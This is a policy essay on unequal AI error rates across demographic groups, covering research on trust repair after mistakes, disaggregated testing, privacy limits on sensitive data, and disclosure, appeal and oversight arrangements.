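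Women saw less benefit for themselves as the bias increased, while men's view of their own benefit did not change. Yet men and women lost trust to a similar degree. Only the extreme bias caused a statistically significant drop in trust compared with no bias. People's willingness to use the adviser also varied with the level of bias.

Men's loss of trust may have been reasonable. Participants rated whether the adviser could be trusted "in general" to make correct recommendations, not whether it could be trusted to advise them personally, so learning that it gave women poor advice was a reason for men to lower their ratings. Men might also have doubted the bank's motives or worried that women in their lives could lose money. A man could reasonably trust the adviser less in general and still use it himself.

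The adviser in the experiment was imaginary, and most participants earned ten cents for taking part. The experiment found no significant difference between men and women, but it could have missed a small one. Draws and colleagues always gave the advantage to men, so people might react differently to an adviser that favoured women. Still, the experiment suggests that people who receive good results can lose trust once they see that others don't, although most users of real systems never see such figures.

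### Why might people trust a system that serves them worse?

Many surveys may measure optimism about AI instead of trust in it. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025) reports preliminary results from 58 Black women in the United States. Among them, 94% were impressed by AI's capabilities and 81% thought it had many beneficial uses. But only 6% believed that organisations use AI ethically, and only 15% supported its use in law enforcement. Women who reported harm from institutions were much more likely to mistrust AI. The researchers recruited participants through community and personal networks, so these percentages may not hold for Black women in general. Still, they show that people can admire the technology and distrust the organisations that use it.

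This explanation is incomplete, because Cheng and colleagues asked about trust directly and still found that non-white participants trusted AI more. But their questions were about AI in general, and a person who answers with a chatbot in mind may have a different opinion of software that screens her job application.

People may also prefer AI because the humans they would otherwise deal with treat them badly. As with the tax app and the free adviser, a system can be less accurate for one group than for others and still be that group's best option. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, surveyed 18 Black adults about health care and then held workshops with most of them. Of the 18, 83% called racial bias in medicine a major problem, and 78% expected it to lessen if doctors used AI more. In an earlier national survey, the figures were 35% and 44%. Some workshop participants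 saw AI as a second opinion that could make an unfair system fairer.

Several participants thought AI would inevitably be biased because humans make it, and they worried about having to trust doctors to use it fairly. All 18 had volunteered for Google's research and were interested in racial equity in health, so they probably had stronger opinions on the subject than most Black Americans.

Other evidence counts against the idea that people turn to AI to escape biased doctors. Robertson and colleagues told some respondents that human doctors can be racially biased and that the AI system had been designed and tested to avoid this, but it made no significant difference to the AI clinic's popularity across the whole sample. Lee and Rich, cited by Parker and colleagues, found that Black participants who mistrusted doctors and nurses considered medical AI just as untrustworthy.

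Haimson suggests that Black participants' attitudes may reflect a "pragmatic or hopeful openness" to what technology could do, even though it has harmed Black people. People can have this hope and still have little trust in current systems. For example, someone who expects AI to improve medicine over the next 20 years can sensibly refuse to let today's version choose her pain medication. Haimson did not test this explanation but proposes interviews to explore it.

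A simpler explanation is that people don't notice they face more errors. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 made about a third more errors in African American English than in standard American English. Someone who writes in the dialect sees only her own results, and most of them are right. Even if she knew the model's error rate in standard English, she would need to check roughly 700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that its error rate was higher for her. She may trust the model as much as other people do because her experience with it is almost as good as theirs.

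People also cannot form an opinion about an AI system they have never heard of. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 90% of people had heard of police facial recognition, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Errors about someone's gender may be easier to notice than other errors. Haimson points out that facial recognition often misclassifies transgender and nonbinary people, and someone labeled with the wrong gender knows at once that the label is wrong. This could help explain why these groups are more negative about AI than Black people, who may never discover that a hidden score underestimated their medical needs. The researchers in these studies did not test this explanation by asking people which errors they had noticed.

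### Relying on AI without trusting it

People sometimes use AI because they cannot get help elsewhere. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, whether they used chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. One participant said that a chatbot was free but that they would "rather an actual therapist in all cases". Another used chatbots for mental health support because they could not afford professional help. Others had nobody they could talk to about their sexuality or gender.

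People can use chatbots often without feeling positive about them. Of the 21 transgender people in the sample, 13 used a chatbot at least once a day but only 7 felt positive about chatbots overall, so at least 6 used one daily without feeling positive about chatbots. A company that judged satisfaction by usage alone might count all 13 as satisfied.

People can feel positive about a chatbot without fully trusting it, and they can use one without acting on what it tells them. Some participants' trust was specific, in Lee and See's terms, because they trusted chatbots for one purpose but not another. One transgender man was generally positive about chatbots but would not mention his gender or sexuality to one, because he feared the government might use the record to track transgender people.

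Despite their need, the LGBTQ+ participants as a group were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot for a given personal problem, though this could be chance because the comparison group had only 13 people. Of the LGBTQ+ participants, 60% felt positive about using chatbots, and some thought a chatbot would be less biased than the people around them. One woman who was considering whether she was nonbinary lived in a rural, religious area and said she would feel more comfortable asking a chatbot than someone she knew. She might be relying on it because she trusts it to treat her better than her neighbours would.

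Statistics on chatbot use don't show whether people prefer a chatbot or would rather see a therapist. In a Pew survey, 15% of Black adults and 7% of white adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The difference could mean that Black adults trust chatbots more, that they have less access to affordable therapy, or both. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they would use if every option were free and available.

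### Comparing a group's trust with its accuracy

None of these surveys compared a group's trust in a system with the system's measured accuracy for that group, so they cannot show which groups trust AI too much or too little. The study by Draws and colleagues comes closest, because its participants saw separate results for men and women. But the results were invented, and participants did not estimate how reliable the adviser would be for people like them.

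A direct test could use speech recognition, where researchers can count the errors. Suppose they recorded people with two accents and asked them how many words in a hundred the software would get wrong for speakers like them. They could then run the software on the same recordings:

| | Errors people expected | Errors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accent | 8 | 5 | Undertrust by 3 |
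| Other accent | 15 | 30 | Overtrust by 15 |

In this invented example, the group that faces more errors trusts the software less but still trusts it far too much. An ordinary attitude survey would show only that this group is more distrustful, and a company might then try to reassure people who need to be warned.

The researchers would also need to ask people how accurate they thought the software was for other people. Someone who correctly expects 30 errors for herself and 5 for other people knows about the gap, while someone who expects 15 for both does not. Finally, the researchers should record whether people check or correct the transcripts, to see how much people rely on the software.

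## What repairs trust, and when should it be repaired?

Apologies and explanations usually restore some trust after a single honest mistake, but less when mistakes repeat or people suspect bad faith. Most experiments on trust repair test whether trust rises, not whether more trust is warranted. If a system still serves a group badly, persuading that group to trust it again creates overtrust. The operator should therefore fix the system and have evidence that the fix works for that group before asking them to rely on it.

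### The main strategies

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four things that people or machines can say after a failure, and how researchers think each one works. An apology expresses regret and encourages forgiveness. A denial rejects the blame or shifts it to someone else, often by misinforming people. An explanation gives the cause of the failure, and a promise turns attention from the past to the future. Institutions can also compensate people they have harmed, or reform the rules, staffing or software that caused the harm.

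Suppose the tax app wrongly tells a migrant that she qualifies for a credit, and she has to repay it with a penalty. The tax office could apologize, blame her employer's records, explain that the app handles foreign income badly, promise to do better, refund the penalty or repair the app. Only the repair makes the app's next answer more likely to be right. An honest explanation also helps, because she learns which answers to check.

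### Incompetence and bad faith

The best response depends partly on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of a tax accountant's job interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and others that she did it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

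An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, and worse when it was dishonesty. The pattern appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how competent they thought she was.

Kim and colleagues explain this by how people weigh evidence. An incompetent accountant can rarely get a difficult return right, so one success is good evidence of skill, while one failure could just be a bad day. But dishonest accountants file plenty of honest returns, so an honest return is weak evidence of honesty, while a single deliberate fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty. An accountant therefore loses much less trust by admitting a mistake than by admitting a fraud.

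In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accusation was true. Denying the accusation generally damaged trust when the ruling contradicted the denial. But when the applicant had deliberately misfiled the return, students rated her about the same on most measures whether she had lied about it or confessed. An institution that chose its responses by their effect on trust could therefore learn to deny bad faith whether or not it was guilty.

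Neither response fully restored trust. Students who heard the applicant's response trusted her more than a separate group did just after hearing the accusation, but generally less than that group did before hearing it.

### Machines that keep making mistakes

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested the four verbal strategies in a virtual warehouse, where a robot picked boxes and a person checked each serial number before the box went onto a conveyor belt. The team lost time and points for wrong boxes. In an experiment with 240 people (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023), no strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Denial did worst, according to Esterwood, and the other three did about equally well. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so they could not tell how much each individual repair had helped.

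*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's later analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Robots that tried to repair trust regained more of it than robots that did not, and apologies and explanations worked best. But the average effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

Individual studies have had conflicting results on denial. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the robot had shown incompetence or a lack of integrity. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial worked, as did justifying the mistake and promising to improve. So Kim and colleagues' advice for a job interview may not apply to robots.

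People may be right not to regain full trust in a robot after it makes mistakes, though Esterwood and Robert present this as a problem for designers. If a robot has picked three wrong boxes out of ten, the best estimate of its accuracy has fallen, and an apology adds no new data on its performance. People who returned to full trust without any sign of improvement would be overtrusting the robot.

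### Explanations can lower trust

An explanation for a failure can reveal a reason worse than people had assumed. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students went on two simulated military missions with a partner, either a robot or a human soldier, who was supposed to steer them away from explosives. On each mission, an explosive went off just ahead of them. The partner blamed one explosion on a weak sensor. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time.

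The students rated their partner's benevolence, meaning how much it acted in their interests, on a five-point scale. When the partner blamed its sensor, the rating rose from 3.1 after the explosion to 3.8, as high as it had been before. When the partner said it had put speed first, the rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Neither explanation returned ratings of the partner's ability to their original level. The results were similar for robot and human partners.

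The students who learned that their partner had put speed before their safety were right to think it less benevolent. An explanation can make trust better calibrated by reducing it, although this would look like a failure in a study that measured only recovered trust.

A true explanation can also correct unwarranted distrust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot partner refused to help at a critical moment because it was evacuating someone. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the rest learned the reason. Trust at first fell about equally in both groups, from roughly 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among players who knew the reason and 6.2 among the others. Restoring trust was appropriate in this case because the robot had been doing its job.

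### Messages that keep trust too high

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested messages from robots that never became more reliable. Sixteen people worked through 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital. For each one, they could send a robot alone or steer it themselves. Robots sent alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. From people's choices, the researchers estimated how likely their trust was to stay high or recover:

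| | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery (no message) | 100% | 21% |

A successful delivery was twice as likely to rebuild trust as the best message. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that good performance repairs trust better than messages do.

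The messages also affected how many points people could expect to earn. A robot sent alone earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, an average of 12.5 points per delivery. Steering it always earned 30. By the reliance threshold for someone who has an alternative, a robot was worth sending alone only if it succeeded more than 86.7% of the time (130/150). People with high trust nearly always sent it alone, while people with low trust did so about half the time. Denial, the best message for keeping trust high, therefore also did the most to keep people on the lower-scoring option, although steering took more effort.

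Mangalindan and colleagues did not draw this conclusion from the scores, but they do reject deceptive denials. They think a robot may deny a mistake only if it wasn't at fault.

### Chatbots that apologise

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and then corrected it, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. Overall, participants preferred apologies that explained the mistake to ones that expressed empathy, and liked a bare "I'm sorry" least.

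The order of preference changed when the chatbot had shown bias. It had suggested nursing or teaching to a young woman who liked solving problems, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. People preferred an apology that recognised how such advice unfairly limits people's choices. The explanation, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, was no more popular than the bare apology, and some people took it for an excuse. A developer who tells a badly served group that the training data was unrepresentative may get the same reaction, even if this is true. But Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, not how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards.

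Apologies may also keep people using a chatbot that has not improved. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, found that its apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. Wrong answers and statements about what ChatGPT could not do both predicted less engagement. The apologies may not have caused students to stay, since students who persist after an error give the chatbot more chances to apologise. If they did cause this, a company that wanted to maximise use would have a reason to make its chatbot apologise more and admit its limits less, though users need the opposite.

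An apology is also weak evidence that behaviour will change. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied AI agents that could apologise to each other and pay compensation, and found that cooperation did not reliably follow either. It recommends judging repair by what an agent does next.

Trust can also depend on who reveals a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people who had believed a chatbot's false statement changed their minds whether the correction came from that chatbot, another chatbot or a webpage. But the chatbot that made the mistake kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. If the same is true of institutions, it is in their interest to disclose unequal error rates before somebody else does. British police chiefs gave up the chance to benefit in this way when they kept quiet about their facial recognition software for more than a year.

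### Repairing trust after institutional betrayal

Most of these experiments concern one machine's mistakes. In *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, Richie, Langhinrichsen-Rohling and colleagues (2026) tested trust repair after an institution had let someone down. They asked 191 American undergraduates to imagine seeing a doctor about persistent headaches or stomach pain. In the story, staff played down and denied the patient's problem, failed to communicate with each other and made it hard to complain.

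Each student then read one of four continuations. The doctor or other care provider discussed what had happened, showed empathy and apologised; an administrator did the same; a representative said that the patient's experience had prompted changes to the organisation; or nobody attempted any repair. The students rated their trust in the healthcare team before and after this second story, and at the end they rated how far they expected to avoid or delay care:

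| | Trust before | Trust after | Change in trust explained | Expected avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational change | 22.1 | 34.4 | 33% | 4.66 |
| Provider's apology | 24.1 | 34.9 | 26% | 3.91 |
| Administrator's apology | 25.3 | 28.8 | 4% | 4.55 |
| No repair | 24.7 | 27.5 | 2% | 5.02 |

The percentages show how large each change was relative to the variation in students' scores. The provider's apology and organisational change both raised trust substantially, to levels that did not differ significantly. The administrator's apology did not leave trust significantly higher than doing nothing did, which suggests that an institution may not repair trust by having a senior official apologise.

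Richie and colleagues found that only students who read the provider's apology expected to avoid care significantly less than students who read of no repair, and that effect was small. They had expected organisational change to work best, because the institution had caused the harm and only reform could protect other patients. The paper's highlights call organisational change particularly effective at reducing avoidance, but the results do not support this.

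According to the highlights, organisational change also produced the largest fall in negative expectations of future care. The score fell from 9.1 to 4.8 after organisational change and from 5.1 to 3.6 after the provider's apology. But the students in the organisational change group happened to be much more pessimistic before they read about any repair, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

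The students imagined both the betrayal and the repair, and answered the questions immediately afterward. Nobody checked later whether their trust lasted or whether they went to the doctor when they were ill. Because the students only read that change was coming, the experiment compared an apology with an announcement of reform. It did not test what happens when patients see a reform work, or wait for one that never arrives.

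### From one person to a community

Trust is probably harder to repair in a community with a long history of mistreatment than it was among these participants. Kim and colleagues chose to study people with little shared history. They expected their findings to hold in longer relationships, but cite an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better after short interactions and denial did so better after longer ones. Fuoli et al. note in *Denial outperforms apology* that specialists in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, whatever experiments on individuals find.

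Communities that have suffered institutional betrayal often have reason to suspect bad faith as well as incompetence. If officials knew about the harm and let it continue, as they did under Robodebt, apologizing confirms that suspicion and denying it would be a lie. Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that neither response will do much to repair trust, and that the institution needs to change what it does. The experiments do not show that it should deny its guilt.

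If an agency has already apologised three times and changed nothing, a fourth apology is also poor evidence that it will change. Compensation may be more convincing because it costs something. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair for a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust. But an institution can pay compensation without changing its practices. South Wales Police paid damages to a man they wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, but the payment did not make later matches more accurate.

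None of these experiments tested repair with a community that an institution had mistreated for years. Richie and colleagues acknowledge that organisational change may matter more when betrayal is repeated or aimed at vulnerable patients, and that people from historically underserved groups may react differently to a personal apology. Their study included 38 Black students, about ten for each version of the story, which is too few to tell whether Black students reacted differently.

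### Why the fix should come first

Suppose the tax office wants migrants to return to its app, which is still right only 76% of the time for them. It runs a well-designed campaign with a sincere apology, and they come to expect the 94% accuracy stated on the home page. The campaign would count as a success in a survey of trust, even though migrants now get more wrong answers because they have stopped seeing the free adviser, who is more accurate for them.

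The campaign apologises to migrants but harms them by persuading them to give up a correct belief. It would be wrong even if every official involved meant well. The office should instead improve the app, measure its accuracy for migrants and publish the result, and only then encourage them to use it.

One way to judge an attempt to repair trust is to ask whether the operator could have made it just as easily if nothing had improved. An office can say "it won't happen again" without changing the software, but it can't as easily produce an independent test showing fewer errors for migrants. Such a test gives migrants a reason to trust the app, while the promise does so only if the office has kept its promises before.

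Fixing the problem before trying to repair trust also makes practical sense. Esterwood advises that robots should master a task first, since they may otherwise lose trust for good. An operator that apologises before fixing the problem will probably have to apologise again.

Even before they fix a system, institutions owe people an acknowledgement of past harm and compensation for it, whatever the effect on their trust. The tax office should immediately tell migrants how often the app is wrong for them, apologise and refund their penalties. If this makes migrants trust the app less, their trust will better match its reliability for them.

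### Repair cannot wait for perfection

The main objection is that distrust does harm while people wait. Those who stay away may miss help they need and may never learn that a system has improved. No system will ever be free of errors, so an operator that waited until its system made none would never invite people to use it again.

But a system is worth using if it is better for people than their alternative. If the tax office raises the app's accuracy for migrants from 76% to 88%, the app will still be less accurate for them than for other users, but more accurate than the adviser, who is right 85% of the time. For every hundred migrants who keep using the adviser, three more will get a wrong answer than if they had used the app. The office should encourage them to return to the app and tell them it is right 88% of the time for migrants. Once they expect that accuracy, their trust has recovered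 as far as it should, even if other users trust the app more. Webb and colleagues similarly suggest that "good enough" trust may be a more realistic aim than full recovery, and may avoid the risk of overtrust.

The objection is stronger when distrust of a system spreads to the institution that uses it. Suppose a hospital's AI misses more illness in Black women, and some of them stop going to the hospital. Staying away could harm them far more than the software would. The hospital has good reason to win back their trust in its doctors without waiting for the AI to be fixed. It can do this honestly if radiologists read these patients' scans themselves in the meantime and the hospital tells patients so.

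A personal apology could help here, since it was the only repair that clearly reduced expected avoidance in Richie and colleagues' experiment. Evidence alone may not reach people who no longer listen to the hospital. But an apology is the easiest repair to offer without changing anything. Richie and colleagues point out that it takes little time and no money, and that the failures that caused the harm will probably continue unless someone addresses them. If a doctor's apology brings a woman back and the same AI then reads her scan unchecked, the hospital has used her trust in the doctor to expose her to a system that does not deserve her trust.

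When no radiologist can take over and the nearest other clinic is hours away, a woman may be better off with a scan that misses more illness in patients like her than with no scan. If so, the clinic can tell her this, as long as it also tells her how often the system misses illness in women like her and that a clear result is not a reason to ignore persistent symptoms.

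## How should deployment and oversight take group differences into account?

Before an organisation uses an AI system on people, it should find out how often the system is wrong for each group, because most later safeguards depend on those figures. For example, a clinic cannot tell a woman how often its software misses illness in women like her unless someone has measured it. Few laws clearly require organisations to measure these error rates, and even fewer require them to tell the people affected.

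### Testing each group before release

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group as well as overall. The main practical difficulty is getting enough cases. If a system is wrong in a share e of n randomly chosen cases, its true error rate probably lies within this margin of e:

margin = 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true rate in about 95% of samples. For an observed error rate of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1 point with 2,000. With 100 cases, the system's true error rate for the group could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

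The margin of error depends on the number of cases tested, not the size of the group, so a group that makes up 5% of users needs as many test cases as any other. A random sample of 2,000 users would include only about 100 members of that group, and testers would have to sample 40,000 users to reach 2,000. It is therefore usually cheaper to recruit extra people from small groups.

Rare outcomes need even larger samples. Suppose a hospital tests its software on scans from 2,000 women in one ethnic group, and 1% of them have cancer. The miss rate depends on only those 20 women. If the software misses two of them, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The hospital needs scans from more women with cancer, because scans from healthy women don't affect the miss rate.

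Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a system is equally accurate for 20 groups and testers check each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look different by luck. Testers should check a surprising result on new cases before acting on it, but they shouldn't ignore it just because it might be a false alarm.

### The privacy cost

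To compare groups, testers have to know who belongs to each one, and records of membership can be dangerous. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion before the Second World War, and the Nazi occupiers used them to find Jews. A transgender person might reasonably prefer a less accurate system to being on a government list of transgender people.

EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examined an exception in the original AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Anyone relying on the exception may use sensitive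 data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must not let other parties access it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect people, but they may make testing less useful. An outside auditor might be unable to check the results without the data, and a provider that has deleted it will find it harder to tell whether the bias has returned. However, National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that processing such data still be allowed only when strictly necessary. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* warns that organisations could abuse the exception, and that having data on ethnicity does not guarantee that they can build a fair system.

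An organisation can often avoid recording every user's ethnicity by testing its system on volunteers, as the laboratory that examined the British police's facial recognition software did. However, the system may make fewer errors on volunteers than on real users. When testers know what causes the errors, they can record that cause instead of ethnicity. The tax office from earlier already knows who has foreign income, so it does not need to ask where anyone's parents were born.

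### A minimum standard for the worst-served group

Once the organisation has the figures, it has to decide whether they are good enough. It could limit the gap between groups, but it could then meet the limit by making the system worse for the group it serves best. A minimum standard for every group avoids this. The obvious minimum is the accuracy of whatever people would otherwise use.

Suppose the tax office improves its app and finds it is right in 88 of 100 test cases for migrants. The free adviser is right 85% of the time. The app's margin of error is 6.4 points, so the office does not yet know that the app is better. If the app were right in 88% of 2,000 cases, the margin would be 1.4 points, and the office could be fairly confident that the app was better.

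This rightly puts the burden of proof on the office instead of on migrants. But if a strict standard makes the office wait for proof about every small group, people the app serves well queue for no reason, and members of a group that is hard to recruit may wait longest for a system that would have helped them. The office can reduce this problem by releasing the app to people for whom it has passed and sending others to the adviser until it has enough cases.

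### Separate thresholds

When a shared cut-off causes the gap, the organisation can use a different one for each group. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 50 missed about half of the sick patients in a small group. Lowering that group's cut-off to 30 would have caught all of its sick patients without any false alarms.

Medicine already uses separate thresholds for some groups. The World Health Organization's cut-off for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. But adjusting for a group can harm it. Until a reform in 2021, widely used American formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their access to a transplant. A separate threshold needs good evidence that the same score means different things in the two groups.

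The law limits separate thresholds more strictly outside medicine. Since 1991, the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. The EU's highest court ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even though their risks differed. In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of their race is direct discrimination, and accurate statistics are generally no defence.

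These laws have a good purpose, because someone who fails by one point will want to know why a neighbour of another race passed with the same score. But they also rule out some corrections that would reduce errors. An employer can still look for a single cut-off that works well for everyone, retrain the model, or stop using a test that predicts performance poorly for one group.

### Telling people how well the system works for them

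*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether telling people about an AI system's limits improves their judgement. In the experiment, 418 people in Britain each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Beforehand, some received only basic information and others saw examples of confident or unconfident assessments. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer.

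*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* found that only this warning affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, and only by some measures. On average, the set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of their case-by-case trust, and the information they had received accounted for another 3%. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them the correct diagnoses.

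The warning was about distorted pictures, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to an error rate for their own group. But it suggests that a paragraph on a welcome screen will have little effect. The tax office should put the app's error rate next to the answer, along with the rate for its free advisers: "For people with foreign income, this app is wrong about 24 times in 100. Our free advisers are wrong about 15 times in 100."

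Developers could also publish how carefully they have tested a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-level scale for this. To reach the third level on bias, a developer must systematically measure several kinds of bias and tell users how large the known ones are. A system at a high level may still perform poorly, because the scale rates how well the developer understands its performance, so users still need the error rates.

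Publishing error rates for each group might frighten people away from a system that would help them. This objection is a reason to publish the alternative's error rate too, since someone who sees only "wrong 12 times in 100" may not realise that the adviser they would otherwise use is wrong more often.

### Adjusting the system to the user's trust

A system could also respond to each user's trust as it changes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose simulated patients, with an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time in most versions. After each of 30 decisions, people learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of ten. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40%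 when it was higher.

In the main experiments, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Giving explanations every time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause also helped people whose trust was high. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking", when it wasn't, did not help.

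These results are promising, but the samples were small, with 20 to 30 people per version. The method also tries to persuade anyone whose trust is below 5. If a migrant rates the tax app 4 out of 10 because it keeps getting her foreign income wrong, the app would argue for its answer, and she might give up a correct belief. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later versions could consider whether trust matches the assistant's real ability. For the migrant, this would have to mean its ability with cases like hers.

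The method also depends on people reporting their trust. The researchers tried to infer it from behaviour, but their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only about 0.5. They warn that companies could use such a model to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when an AI is tracking their trust.

### A human route without a penalty

Accuracy figures are of little use to someone who has no other option, so people need a way to reach a human that doesn't cost them more than they gain from it. Suppose a migrant has to file a claim, and a right answer gains her €100 while a wrong one costs her €400. If the app is right 76% of the time and a human adviser 85%, she loses €20 on average with the app and gains €25 with the adviser, so the adviser is worth €45 more to her. But seeing him could cost her more than that if she has to give up half a day's pay and buy a train ticket,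 and she would then be better off with the app. The tax office might then take her use of the app as a sign that she prefers it.

An opt-out can also get worse after it opens. Most users stay with the app, so the adviser's office looks like an easy place to save money. Suppose 16 people a day arrive at random at an office that can handle 20. A standard queueing formula puts the average time from arrival to finish at a quarter of a working day. If the office cuts its capacity by 15%, to 17 people a day, that average rises to a full day. The delay matters most to the people for whom the app works worst, because they need the office most.

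The operator should therefore publish waiting times and results for both the app and the human advisers. It should not treat a request for a human as a sign of fraud. The adviser also has to form an independent opinion, because reading out the app's answer only gives people the same answer more slowly.

Automation can still save money when the office pays for both the app and advisers. If the app serves nine in ten people well, the office needs far fewer advisers than before, and it can spend part of the savings on keeping the remaining advisers good. It could also send people with foreign income straight to an adviser by default, since many people never change a default.

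An opt-out does nothing for people whom a system targets. Nobody can opt out of being a police suspect.

### Recourse and complaints

People who cannot avoid a system need a way to correct its mistakes. They first have to know that software influenced the decision and what information the software used. An appeal should be free, and the operator should suspend any penalty until a person with the power to change the decision has reviewed it. Some people will appeal just to delay paying what they owe, but a late payment harms an agency less than a wrongful eviction harms a tenant.

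When an appeal reveals a fault, the operator should look for everyone else it affected. Otherwise only people with the time and confidence to appeal will benefit, as happened under Robodebt.

Operators should record complaints by group, but complaint rates are a poor measure of error rates. Suppose 900 people in the tax app's well-served group get 36 wrong answers, and half of those affected complain. In the badly served group, 100 people get 24 wrong answers, but only one in twelve complains, because the others don't notice the mistake or don't expect anyone to help. Both groups then produce two complaints per hundred users, although the badly served group's error rate is six times as high. To detect the difference, the office has to check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

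### Who decides how much error is acceptable?

The organisation that builds or buys a system usually decides how many errors are acceptable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not set a maximum error rate. Providers know the technology best, but they save money by accepting more errors, and other people suffer most of the consequences.

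A regulator has less of a conflict of interest, and could set a limit for each use. It would still have to decide how many false accusations of fraud are acceptable for each real fraud caught, and technical expertise cannot settle that. The people who might be falsely accused know best how an accusation would affect their lives, so the regulator should at least ask them before setting the limit.

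People can be asked for their views without being given a say in the decision. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to EU leaders presenting the Omnibus as a technical simplification, and said many civil society organisations disagreed with those leaders. The Council, which represents national governments, approved the Omnibus the same month.

### Can a community refuse?

Some communities have refused systems through politics or the courts. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. After civil society groups sued, a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI, a system that searched for benefits fraud in poor neighbourhoods, violated the right to privacy. Other communities have kept control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speakers and used the recordings to build its own speech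 recognition instead of giving them to large technology companies.

The argument for a right to refuse is strongest when people cannot refuse individually. A woman can decline to use a tax app, but she can't remove her face from a police search. If the system also makes more errors about people like her, a citywide vote is not enough to protect her, because a majority that rarely suffers those errors could vote to keep the system.

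But a group veto also has problems, because members of a group disagree with each other and the people who speak for it may not represent them. The parents of a murdered Black teenager might want police to use software that a Black civil rights organisation opposes. A veto over a hospital's AI could deny scans to patients who would have accepted the risk.

A reasonable compromise is to let individuals decide whether to use a system where possible, and to require public approval for systems they cannot avoid. Elected representatives should see the error rates for each group before they vote, and approval should expire so that the operator has to justify the system again. The minimum standard for the worst-served group should apply whatever the majority wants.

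### What the law requires

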